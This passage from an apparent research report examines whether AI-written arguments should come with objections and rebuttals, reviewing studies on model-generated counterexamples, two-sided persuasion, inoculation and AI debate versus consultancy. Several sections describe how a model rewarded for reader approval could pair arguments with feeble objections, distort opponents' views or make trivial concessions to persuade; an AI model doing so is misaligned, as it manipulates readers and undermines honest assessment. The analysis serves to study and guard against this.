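If the only objection to an argument for fatalism is "people feel free", readers learn nothing about the argument, because the same objection would apply equally to a sound argument for fatalism, if there is one. Readers who already believe in free will get an excuse to dismiss the argument. More sceptical readers will notice that people would feel free even if fatalism were true, and may conclude that the argument has withstood its strongest objection. Weak objections may also make readers more resistant to better ones later (see the section on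 rebuttals).

### How well models write objections

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks, including finding premises, spotting fallacies, rating arguments and writing counterarguments. The automatic score for the writing tasks measures only how closely a text resembles a reference answer, so three people were also hired to rate 400 counterarguments to posts from the online forum ChangeMyView. The best model, Mistral-22b trained on this task, averaged 3.49 out of 5 for countering the post but only 2.67 for relevance. When trained only on other tasks, it averaged 2.81 and 2.22. The models were better at opposing a post than at staying relevant to it, which is a reason to keep the step that discards irrelevant objections.

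Mistral-22b is small and old, and current models surely write better objections. But a stronger model had trouble with a task closer to philosophy. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "A game is an activity done for fun". One copy of a model looked for a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. Some of the counterexamples were excellent. Against the definition of a game, Claude Opus 4.5 described a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the evening but is still playing a game. Five human raters, all academics or philosophy graduate students, accepted that case, but on average they accepted only 32% of a sample of 60 of Opus's counterexamples.

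The counterexamples got worse over the rounds. Opus, acting as judge, accepted 69% of the first counterexamples in its own chains, but only 17% to 30% in rounds six to ten. It kept producing objections after it had mostly run out of good ones. Readers of a careful argument could likewise see a confident objection only because the system had to supply one. Letting the model return "N/A" should help if it can tell when to do so.

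### How well models judge objections

Ranking may be the weakest step in the procedure. Drucker and Mahowald gave Opus 4.5 the same 60 counterexamples to judge, and it accepted 60% of them, almost twice the human rate. In 96 of the 108 individual judgments where a human rater and Opus disagreed, the person had rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted. One of these counterexamples involved children playing make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people denied that this was a game, but Opus classified it as one and cited developmental psychologists and game theorists as authorities.

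The humans often disagreed among themselves too, so their verdicts can't be treated as the correct answers. Opus agreed with the human majority on 68% of the items, about as often as one human agreed with another. It mostly seems to have been more lenient than the humans, which a designer could partly correct by making the standard for acceptance stricter.

One text in the collection by Cooper and colleagues claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what someone believes. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it "devastating". A better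 critique targets the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. The raters gave that critique 0.95 or more. A system that showed readers the bad but seemingly rigorous critique would have directed them to the wrong premise.

On average, models do better than this example suggests. When Cooper and colleagues had models rank critiques of the same text, GPT-5 made a little under half the errors of a random ranking, counting bigger mistakes more heavily. GPT-5's individual scores differed from Cooper's by an average of 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Oesterheld's differed from hers by 0.139. Newer models generally beat older ones from the same company, so today's models are probably closer to her scores. Extra "thinking" before the answer made little difference, helping some models slightly and hurting others. Cooper and colleagues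 suspect that training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, doesn't carry over to questions like these.

Models also had trouble judging arguments in other tests. Of the five skills that Ajjour and colleagues measured, models had the most trouble assessing the quality of arguments, and larger models improved least on this skill. GPT-4.1, the best model they tested, scored 0.477 out of 1 on those tasks when given a few examples, compared with 0.664 on tasks about an argument's perspective.

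In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) had six models grade 35 counterarguments that students had written against AI-generated texts. Agreement with the teacher was 0.33 for five of the models and 0.17 for the sixth, where 1 is perfect agreement. According to its comments, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant judged content by word count, checked references by looking for dates and links, and filled in neutral default scores for qualities that needed closer reading. A designer who collects only the scores would miss this. Because students wrote the counterarguments, the experiment doesn't show how well models grade AI-written objections.

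*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) reran four political psychology studies on ten models. Two of the studies asked for ratings of arguments for and against a policy. In one, the models' ratings correlated moderately with human ratings (0.23 to 0.52). In the other, the correlations were close to zero. Agreement with people is a poor test of how well a model judges soundness, though, since people may rate an argument as strong because they already like its conclusion. The models' opinions on a policy also followed their ratings of the arguments less closely than people's opinions did, so a high rating from a model doesn't reliably mean that the argument influenced its opinion.

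A well-written case for something false can also change a model's answer, which matters when one model judges whether another has answered an objection. *Who Flips?* (2026) had models write the strongest case they could for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and reports that these counterarguments expose unstable answers, whether the same model or a different one wrote them. Judging would be safer if the model compared both sides more than once, in both orders, and only the verdicts that stayed the same counted.

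### When one model writes both sides

The cheapest design has the model that wrote the argument write the objection too. This creates two risks. One is a shared blind spot: a model that overlooked a false premise while writing may overlook it again while searching for objections. The other is a feeble objection, a token complaint that makes the argument look better by comparison. Training could encourage feeble objections. If a developer rewards a model when readers accept its arguments, the model does best by pairing each argument with an objection that readers can easily dismiss. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that objections might suffer even without such a reward, since a model that believes its argument must then argue against its own view. (The section on AI devil's advocates compares assigned dissent with the sincere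 kind.)

Asking for the objection in a fresh conversation takes almost no effort and should slightly reduce both risks. The model sees no sign that it wrote the argument, and its only task is to refute what it reads. Finding a flaw in a finished text is often easier than avoiding it while writing. But a fresh conversation won't help if the model can't think of the objection at all.

Using a second model from another company may not help much, because different companies' models tend to produce the same arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by five companies' models on 195 questions from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, meaning that no other writer made substantially the same one, compared with 3.4% of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed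 with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued that. Others discussed religious purification, or how ideas of cleanliness vary between cultures.

Part of the gap may reflect how the newspaper put the series together, since editors who invite several people to a debate presumably want them to differ. The comparison also measures variety, not quality. Several writers may make the same point because it is the best one, and the standard objection to the tea argument is common because it is strong. But common objections can miss the problem when an argument has an unusual flaw.

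Asking for variety helps. When Kim, Chang and colleagues told the models to make their essays as different as possible, a typical model covered about half of the distinct human arguments, and the five models together covered 73.9%. Together they covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those made by a single person. So a designer who pools several models can expect to find nearly all the familiar objections but miss a fair number of the unusual ones. The ranking step may then discard some of the unusual objections the models did find, because all six automated evaluators in the experiment tended to prefer essays with common arguments, which won in 59% to 75% of debates.

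The second model also has to be good. In the experiment by Drucker and Mahowald, some chains alternated at random between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In those chains, 48% of the first counterexamples were valid, compared with 69% when Opus 4.5 worked alone on the same definitions. Opus judged both sets and may have favoured its own work. Even so, a weaker second model could easily find fewer real flaws than the model that wrote the argument.

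Retrieval, in which the system searches published work before writing, supplies ideas that the model doesn't have to think of itself. *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) is one attempt to build counterarguments this way. For the tea argument, an encyclopedia entry supplies the right objection. But retrieval can also supply an objection to a slightly different argument. A system that found the discussion of infallible foreknowledge might attack a premise that the tea argument doesn't contain and miss the faulty inference. The models whose counterarguments scored so poorly for relevance in *ArgBench* had Wikipedia passages to work with. Retrieval may also find nothing relevant when the argument is new.

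Human review takes the most time of any option. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique of a short text, so an expert who ranks six candidate objections at ten minutes each spends an hour on one argument. Raters also need time to discuss their scores. In a test on 52 critiques, they spent seven or eight hours in meetings and settled all but three of their large disagreements, which commonly came from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail in a critique. In one case, they came to agree closely on how strong a critique was while still disagreeing about whether its conclusion was correct. The time may be well spent, because people seem to gain from hearing the other side in a way that some models don't (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026).

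An hour of expert time is reasonable for an argument that thousands of people will read or that might guide an irreversible decision, but not for an ordinary chat. For a chat, the practical choice is to pool candidate objections from two or three strong models, add any found in a quick search, and have a model that wrote none of them do the ranking. Experts can then review a random sample of the results to find out how often the system picks the Aunt Dahlia sort of objection.

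## Deciding whether the objection may be rebutted, and in what order

The AI that wrote an argument can nearly always write an answer to an objection to it, and the answer will usually read well. The designer has to decide whether to show readers the answer.

One objection to the earlier argument that parents owe nothing extra to their own children is that having a child creates a commitment. A chatbot allowed to reply might write, "But commitments don't always create duties. A gang member is committed to the gang." This shows only that some commitments create no duties, and leaves open whether a parent's does. Because the reply sounds like a refutation, a reader may miss this and end up more confident in the argument than if the objection had never come up.

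### What answering critics does to persuasion

In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, pooled 107 studies with 20,111 participants that compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which mention opposing arguments. He restates the results in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Two-sided messages that rebutted the opposing arguments persuaded more than one-sided messages did, with an average correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. Two-sided messages that left them unrebutted persuaded less than one-sided messages did, with an average correlation of −0.05 across 65 studies.

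These correlations are small. If half of all readers end up persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 means that the rebutting message persuades about 54 readers in 100 and the one-sided message about 46. A correlation of −0.05 means that the unrebutted message persuades about 47 or 48 in 100 and the one-sided message about 52 or 53.

Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis ranked the three kinds of message in the same order. *Testing a model of message sidedness*, a 1990 experiment, compared all three directly and found the same pattern across 17 messages. The direct comparison is useful because a designer who has already decided to show an objection still has to choose whether to rebut it. O'Keefe's averages compare those two options only indirectly, through the one-sided message. Adding his two differences gives a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the rebuttal may matter more than either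 average suggests.

Advertising was an exception. Advertisements that admitted a drawback without answering it were more credible than one-sided advertisements, and about equally persuasive. Those that answered the drawback showed no clear difference from one-sided advertisements on either measure, though O'Keefe found few such studies. Perhaps people expect advertisers to hide drawbacks and give them credit for admitting one. If so, readers who think of a chatbot as a kind of salesman might react the same way.

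Across all the studies, O'Keefe found that neither people's starting position nor their education had much influence on whether one-sided or two-sided messages worked better. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that educated readers will see through an answered objection. Researchers had expected the audience to matter, and Hovland and colleagues had reported in 1949 that two-sided messages worked better on people who disagreed at the start, and one-sided messages on people who already agreed.

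The effect of two-sidedness varies widely around these averages. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in designing a message, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. When they combined rebutting and non-rebutting messages, the average effect of two-sidedness was −0.002, the smallest of the 30, because the two kinds of message have opposite effects that cancel out. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result should fall 95% of the time, ran from −0.28 to 0.27. At the low end, a two-sided message persuades about 36 readers in 100 and a one-sided message about 64, and at the high end the figures are roughly reversed.

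Specifying the conditions more closely didn't make the effects much easier to predict. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 93 averages for particular kinds of message or audience, across all the design choices, and 90 of them had prediction intervals that included both gains and losses. So nobody can confidently predict how a rebuttal will affect a particular argument. The average still matters to a designer who shows millions of arguments.

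### Why the rebuttal helps unsound arguments too

An AI that raises an objection and answers it has written a refutational two-sided message. Outside advertising, such messages persuade slightly more people than one-sided ones. The researchers measured how far people moved toward a message's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion was right. An AI that adds an answered objection to an unsound argument will therefore probably win over a few more readers.

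An argument that rebuts the objection will probably also look fairer. O'Keefe found that, outside advertising, messages that rebutted the other side were more credible than one-sided messages. *The impact of refutation on credibility* reports an experiment in which 853 teenagers read messages against binge drinking and marijuana. The messages that rebutted the other side were also more credible than those that only mentioned it.

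We can estimate the size of the problem using the invented readers from the section on setting the goal, who accepted 80% of sound arguments and 70% of unsound ones when they saw the argument alone. A correlation of 0.08 corresponds to a shift of about 0.16 standard deviations. If an answered objection makes every argument seem that much more convincing, acceptance rises to 84% for sound arguments and 75% for unsound ones. The readers' ability to tell them apart, d′, stays at 0.32, and correct judgments fall from 55 in 100 to about 54. The harm is small, but the objection takes up the reader's time without bringing the kind of improvement the designer hoped for, as in Design A, where an objection raised correct judgments to 67 in 100.

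The calculation assumes that a rebuttal helps sound and unsound arguments equally. The two-sided message studies can't settle whether it does, because they measured persuasion, not accuracy. There is some reason to hope that a rebuttal helps sound arguments more. In his 2002 paper, O'Keefe describes experiments in which people read strong or weak arguments under conditions that encouraged them to think more or less. Strong arguments persuaded more people, and their lead grew when people thought harder. Reading an objection and a rebuttal might make people think harder, but it might equally give them the impression that somebody has already done the thinking for them.

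Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, came a little closer to measuring accuracy, because the conclusion their messages argued for was true. They showed 543 Chinese adults a false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. One version gave only the evidence that the vaccine is safe. The other first acknowledged common worries about its risks and then rebutted them. Belief that the vaccine is safe averaged 5.34 out of 7 after the first version and 5.65 after the second. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, somewhat above O'Keefe's average.

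The researchers also varied whether the correction was attributed to the chatbot DeepSeek, China's National Health Commission or no particular source. People believed the health commission more than the chatbot, by 0.41 points. Still, an AI label doesn't seem to cancel the advantage of answering critics. The rebuttal seemed to help most under the chatbot label, where belief rose from 5.09 to 5.56, although the differences between labels could easily be due to chance.

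The advantage was welcome here because the correction was right. But a chatbot that wrongly warned pregnant women against the vaccine could have used the same format, and the experiment didn't test that. It also covered only one topic and measured belief once, immediately after reading. Because no group saw only the false claim, the experiment couldn't show how much either correction changed anyone's mind.

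### Inoculation

An answered objection may also change how readers respond to objections they meet later. According to inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed around 1960, people who first meet a weakened version of an argument, together with a refutation, can build resistance to the full-strength version. This is roughly how people build resistance to a virus.

*Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, a review of inoculation theory, describes threat and refutation as the theory's two components. Threat is people's realisation that their position is open to attack, which motivates them to defend it. Refutation gives them something to defend it with. A weak objection can supply both. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* adds that more threat doesn't necessarily produce more resistance, and that threat may only need to reach a threshold.

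McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested 168 students on four health beliefs that almost nobody at their university questioned, such as that everyone should see a doctor once a year. Some students read a 600-word attack on a belief. They might also read, before or after the attack, arguments supporting the belief, a refutation of two objections to it, or both. The refuted objections were either the ones in the attack or different ones. The table shows how strongly students held the belief at the end, on a scale from 1 to 15.

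| What students read, in order | Final belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the belief | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutation of the same objections, then attack | 12.16 |
| Refutation of different objections, then attack | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments, refutation of different objections, then attack | 11.30 |
| Attack, then refutation of the same objections | 12.31 |

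Refuting an objection in advance gave nearly complete protection against a stronger version of the same objection. By itself, it gave no protection against new ones. But students who also read supporting arguments held up fairly well against objections that nobody had answered for them. (Results elsewhere are mixed. *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents* reports that inoculation with different objections also works, but that some studies find it weaker. *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* cites a meta-analysis of 54 cases in which inoculation increased resistance overall.)

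When a chatbot argues for a conclusion, raises a weak objection and answers it, it gives the reader both the supporting arguments and the refutation that protected McGuire's students. If the argument is unsound, including the weak objection may do more harm than leaving it out, because a reader who later meets a philosopher with a good objection may be harder to convince than someone who read only the argument.

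The last row of the table shows an equal problem for paired objections. The attack lowered belief by 2.5 points, and a refutation read afterwards reversed almost all of that drop. McGuire told the students at the end that the messages were propaganda, not necessarily written with regard for the evidence. A rebuttal that follows a strong objection could likewise undo the objection's effect, even if the rebuttal is bad.

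McGuire chose beliefs that his students had probably never heard anyone attack, and he measured those beliefs within the same two-hour session. Few philosophical theses are that secure, and a reader who has just got one from a chatbot presumably holds it more loosely than a belief about annual check-ups. The effect on such a reader could be weaker or absent.

Banning rebuttals wouldn't remove the danger entirely, because a mild objection may inoculate people even when nobody rebuts it. Okuno, Arai and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Refutational Two-Sided Messages on Attitudes Toward Novel Vaccines*, gave 1,184 people in Japan information in favour of a vaccine. One group read only this information. A second also read that 15–30% of recipients have side effects, and a third read both this and that most side effects are mild and pass in a few days. Everyone then read a message about the vaccine's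 side effects. Among participants asked about a vaccine for a fictitious new disease, those who had first read only the benefits became less willing to have it, while both other groups became more willing. The result needs repeating, since reading about side effects rarely makes people more willing to be vaccinated, but it suggests another reason to insist on the strongest objection available.

In *Evidential Preemption*, Endre Begby examines a similar tactic, in which speakers mention contrary evidence in advance to suggest that it is misleading or that they have already taken it into account. The standard form is "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". When the hearer later meets someone who says q, it no longer seems new. Begby thinks this allows a kind of manipulation he calls epistemic grooming, but he also thinks the tactic can legitimately guide people with a limited ability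 to weigh evidence. *Against Evidential Preemption* (2026), a reply to Begby, explains that he thinks the warning can change how hearers *ought* to treat the later testimony. His view is less plausible when q comes with an argument, because the hearer can then examine the argument and needn't rely on anyone's word.

### Who gets to state the objection

An AI that answers an objection normally restates it first, and the restatement can be weaker than the original. For example, "parenthood creates a commitment" can become "parents feel committed to their children", which is much easier to dismiss.

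Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, tested the effects of distorting an opponent's reasons. In each of six dialogues, one speaker gave two reasons for donating to a particular charity, and a second speaker argued for another charity. Before making that argument, the second speaker restated the first speaker's reasons accurately, distorted them, or didn't restate them. Separate groups of 200 people rated how trustworthy the second speaker was, how reasonable the reply was and how persuasive it was.

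Distorting the opponent's view lowered trust by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale and ratings of reasonableness by 0.67, compared with not restating it. Distortion had no detectable effect on persuasion, which Younis measured by agreement and by which charity people would choose. Accurate restatement did no better than no restatement on any measure. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends restating an opponent's view clearly and fairly before criticising it, partly because this should make the opponent more receptive, but the readers in this study were onlookers rather than the opponent being criticised.

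So people noticed that something was wrong with the distorted replies, but the replies worked just as well. These readers also had the advantage of seeing the first speaker's own words. When a single AI writes the argument, the objection and the rebuttal, the reader sees only the AI's version of the objection and has nothing to compare it with.

Casual readers may be at greater risk. Younis describes an earlier experiment in which a candidate for public office distorted an opponent's argument. The distortion gained the candidate support when people thought the election was in a distant state, but not when they thought it was in their own. Someone idly asking a chatbot about ethics is perhaps more like the people who thought the election was in a distant state and had nothing at stake.

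If a rebuttal appears, the objection should come from a separate writer and appear in full above it. The rebuttal should quote the sentence it disputes, so that a reader could see that the reply is about feelings when the objection was about commitment.

### Which should come first

Research on order gives limited guidance. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. Most read two texts, one about individual studies that seemed to support homeopathy and one about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. After each text, they rated how trustworthy research on homeopathy was.

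In each experiment, participants who read the supportive studies first were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to give up their belief. The proposed explanation is that people want to be consistent, so someone who has just called the research trustworthy can't comfortably dismiss the consensus that comes out of it. In the third experiment, the order made no clear difference for participants who read both texts without rating anything in between.

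The third experiment also had a group that read only about the consensus. More people gave up their belief in this group than in any other, and significantly more than in three of the four groups that read two-sided versions. Because the consensus is correct, the additional evidence, although real, mostly made readers less accurate. A sound argument may likewise persuade fewer readers when it is presented with a genuine but misleading consideration that goes unanswered.

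Xu and Petty reached a different conclusion about order, advising speakers to acknowledge the audience's view at the end of the message. Their earlier paper, *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (2022), reports three studies with 963 people. The stronger a person's attitude was, the more a two-sided message outdid a one-sided one in making that person open to the other view. People seemed to appreciate a speaker who acknowledged what they thought.

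The homeopathy paper gives two reasons for the disagreement. First, Xu and Petty measured openness to the other side, not whether people changed their minds. Second, their acknowledgement-first message opened with a statement that it would explain why face masks matter, which probably undermined the acknowledgement.

Xu and Petty's work suggests a risk in pairing an AI's argument with an objection. Readers who already agree with the objection are the most likely to resist the argument. Seeing their own view on the screen may make them more willing to consider the argument, whether or not it is sound.

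McGuire had predicted several effects of order and found essentially none. His students ended at about the same level whether they read the refutation before the attack or after it. Taken together, these studies suggest that order matters less than whether the reader has to commit to something between the two texts. A system that asks "Do you accept this argument?" before it shows the objection could make readers defend their first answer. (The section on when to show an objection returns to this.)

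With so little evidence about order, the designer can choose the one that is easiest to follow. An objection to a premise is easier to understand after reading the premise, so it should usually come after the argument. Anthropic follows this order too, instructing Claude to end persuasive content with opposing perspectives.

### The case for allowing a rebuttal

A rebuttal may spoil a good objection, but it can help readers when the objection is a bad one, as many are. Suppose an AI argues that a belief can be reasonable but false, since good evidence sometimes misleads people, and concludes that ancient astronomers who thought the sun went round the earth weren't necessarily unreasonable. The objection is that nobody can *know* something false. This is true but irrelevant, because the argument is about reasonable belief, not knowledge. A one-sentence rebuttal could explain this. Without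 it, a reader who doesn't separate the two ideas may reject a sound argument.

Leaving a bad objection unanswered misinforms readers, and bad objections could be common. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, human raters rejected most of Claude Opus 4.5's counterexamples, and Opus judged them more leniently than the raters did.

Answering objections is also part of arguing well. O'Keefe's 2002 paper draws on a theory of argument in which anyone who makes a claim has an obligation to defend it when challenged. Mentioning an objection and moving on does not meet that obligation. A reader also learns something from seeing the AI fail to answer a fair challenge, but only if it had a chance to answer.

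Another reason to expect rebuttals to help is similar to the reason for showing objections. A rebuttal can point to a real mistake if the objection is wrong, but if the objection is correct, the rebuttal must itself contain a mistake, as the one about the gang did, and an attentive reader may catch it.

Whether this is worth the risk depends on how well the objections are already working. In the earlier table, Design A stopped readers from accepting 15 unsound arguments and cost them 3 sound ones. A rebuttal could therefore recover at most 3 sound arguments, and it could let 15 unsound ones back in. Let p be the share of the lost sound arguments that rebuttals win back, and q the share of the stopped unsound arguments that they revive. Rebuttals then improve on Design A only if

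3p > 15q, or p > 5q.

Design B stopped 15 unsound arguments but also stopped 15 sound ones, so rebuttals help under Design B whenever p is greater than q. If they restore two thirds of those sound arguments and one third of the unsound ones, correct judgments under Design B rise from 55 to 60. Under Design A, the same rebuttals lower correct judgments from 67 to 64.

Rebuttals therefore help most where objections make readers discount arguments in general, and do the most harm where objections already work well. A designer who doesn't know which situation applies should find out before letting the AI rebut objections.

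### Four formats compared

With no rebuttal, the reader sees the argument and then the objection. The two-sided message studies suggest that this makes readers slightly less likely to accept the argument, with the risk that it does so whether or not the argument is sound. Omitting the rebuttal suits systems whose objections have passed a serious check, and decisions in which accepting an unsound argument would be much worse than rejecting a sound one.

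Letting the same AI answer the objection is the easiest format to build but the hardest to trust. The advocate gets the last word and can pick the part of the objection that is easiest to answer. If the developer trained it on readers' approval, that training also rewarded sounding right. This format comes closest to the messages that persuaded most people in O'Keefe's review and those that protected beliefs in McGuire's experiment. A separate objector and the quoting rule would help, but neither would stop the AI from writing a fluent reply like the one about the gang.

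A counter-reply deals with that case. The objector can answer that some commitments create no duties, but that the question is whether a parent's does. It can also complain if the rebuttal has distorted the objection. The price is more reading, and a mistaken objector gets a second chance to mislead. (The next section covers experiments in which two AIs exchange several rounds, and the section on philosophical arguments takes up the fact that replies in philosophy have no natural end.)

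The counter-reply is more informative if the objector may concede when an objection fails, instead of always defending it. But concessions are also persuasive. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) examined 3,051 debates on the forum ChangeMyView and found that concession and empathy were associated with more changes of mind, and direct challenge with fewer. An AI could therefore concede something trivial to make the rest of its case more persuasive. Readers should be able to see which premise a concession affects.

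The remaining option is to show the rebuttal only when the reader asks for it. Most people would then see only the argument and the objection, and anyone puzzled by the objection could read further. Few may bother, just as most participants in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues never opened a source link. Those who do ask may mostly be readers who like the conclusion and feel uneasy about the objection. Readers who dislike the conclusion can stop at the objection, satisfied, so both groups would leave with more or less the opinions they came with.

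A third model could make the choice instead of the reader. It would read the argument, the objection and the rebuttal, none of which it wrote, and the system would show the rebuttal only if this model judged that the objection fails. The reader of the argument about astronomers would get the one sentence that clears things up, but the reader of the argument about parents would not get the gang. The result then depends on the judge, which may be too lenient toward objections, as Opus was, or too ready to accept a rebuttal because it is polished.

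None of the studies in this section compared these formats using both sound and unsound arguments. Until one does, a reasonable default is to put the objection last and let the arguing AI reply only to correct a factual error or to point out that the objection attacks something the argument never claimed. This rule would allow a reply to the objection about knowledge, but not the reply about the gang, because that reply corrects nothing.

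## Experiments that show readers the case for and against

Several research teams have shown people an AI's case for a claim together with an AI's case against it, then counted how often people reached the right answer. None of these experiments tested the exact format of an argument paired with its strongest objection, but they come closer than the research on two-sided messages because they measured accuracy as well as persuasion. Seeing both sides generally made people less likely to be misled when the AI was wrong, but it also made them less accurate when the AI was right.

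### Explaining why a claim is true and why it is false

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. Each participant was in one of five groups and judged 20 claims, half of them false. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) of whether the claim was true and why. The third saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one of why the claim was true and one of why it was false. The other two groups saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, either alone or with the single explanation.

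The table shows how often people judged correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict on the claim.

| | Single explanation right | Single explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Paragraphs and single explanation | 87% | 43% |

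When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people were less accurate than with no help. Showing them both sides removed that disadvantage, raising their accuracy on these claims from 35% to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims ChatGPT had got right.

ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so the loss in accuracy on those claims outweighed the gain on the rest. Weighting the columns by these shares gives an overall accuracy of about 76% with the single explanation (Si and colleagues measured 74%) and 69% with both sides. By the break-even formula from the section on setting the goal, showing both sides would have given higher accuracy only if ChatGPT had been right less than 60% of the time.

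Showing both sides also did no better than showing the Wikipedia paragraphs. Reading the paragraphs took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1.0 for the single explanation, but it let people check the facts themselves.

People's comments suggest that some of the benefit came from ChatGPT's poor arguments for the wrong answer. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's case against it cited proposals for future missions as proof of other visits, then objected that Neptune has 14 moons, which supports the claim. In about a quarter of the comments that Si and colleagues analysed, people reported that both explanations supported the same answer, which made the choice easy. Current models can argue for a false claim without making such mistakes, so readers today would get less of this help.

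The drawback of showing both sides may also be smaller than it appears. People who saw both sides never learned which verdict ChatGPT favoured, so they lost a useful clue as well as gaining a second argument. A reader who sees an AI's argument followed by an objection still knows what the AI concluded.

### A lone adviser compared with two opposing ones

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied people who already had strong opinions. From 650 candidates they chose 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims that scientists had studied, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They gave a verdict before and after three rounds of argument with GPT-4o, in which they could ask questions.

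In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a verdict the researchers had picked at random, so that verdict was wrong about half the time. After discarding poor-quality work, the researchers had 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after the sessions.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
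| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate ended 10 points ahead of consultancy overall. It led by 15 points among people with mainstream views, largely because they switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often, in 8.6% of debate sessions compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

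Among sceptics, debate's lead over the lone consultant was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised their accuracy by 7 points, the same as for the mainstream group, but the consultant made sceptics more accurate and the mainstream group less. Even that difference is uncertain, because Rahman and colleagues' test of whether debate's advantage depended on people's views was not significant (p = 0.13).

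People's confidence was also more realistic after debate than after talking to a lone consultant. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the truth (lower is better), was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

### How reliable a lone adviser has to be

The consultant in this experiment was an unusually bad adviser, since a coin flip could have decided which answer it argued for. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But a chatbot normally argues for its own best answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee AI systems, therefore has the AI choose which answer to argue for, a set-up known as open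 consultancy.

Readers can use the session counts published by Rahman and colleagues to estimate how reliable a single adviser would have to be to outperform a debate.

| Consultant argued for | Person's first verdict | Sessions | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | Right | 135 | 121 |
| Right verdict | Wrong | 83 | 62 |
| Wrong verdict | Right | 140 | 69 |
| Wrong verdict | Wrong | 90 | 17 |

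With a consultant who was right, people ended up correct in 183 of 218 sessions, or 84%. With one who was wrong, they ended up correct in 86 of 230, or 37%. If r is the share of the time that the adviser is right, a lone adviser matches debate's 70% when

0.84r + 0.37(1 − r) = 0.70, which gives r ≈ 0.70.

Debate therefore produces more correct answers than a lone adviser only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. With an adviser who was right 90% of the time, people would be correct in about 79% of cases, well above the rate with debate.

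Rahman and colleagues didn't calculate this break-even themselves, and it rests on several assumptions. One is that people would respond to a reliable adviser as they did to this one. They would probably trust it more and so follow it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Another is that an AI misleads people equally whether it is honestly mistaken or has been told to argue for a falsehood. Honest mistakes may be more dangerous, because they tend to occur on hard questions where the reader is also likely to go wrong. The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally bad.

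The estimate is also imprecise. Sampling error alone gives a range from about 58% to 83%, and the real uncertainty is larger because each person took part in many sessions. The same calculation gives a break-even of about 74% for the mainstream group and 63% for the sceptics.

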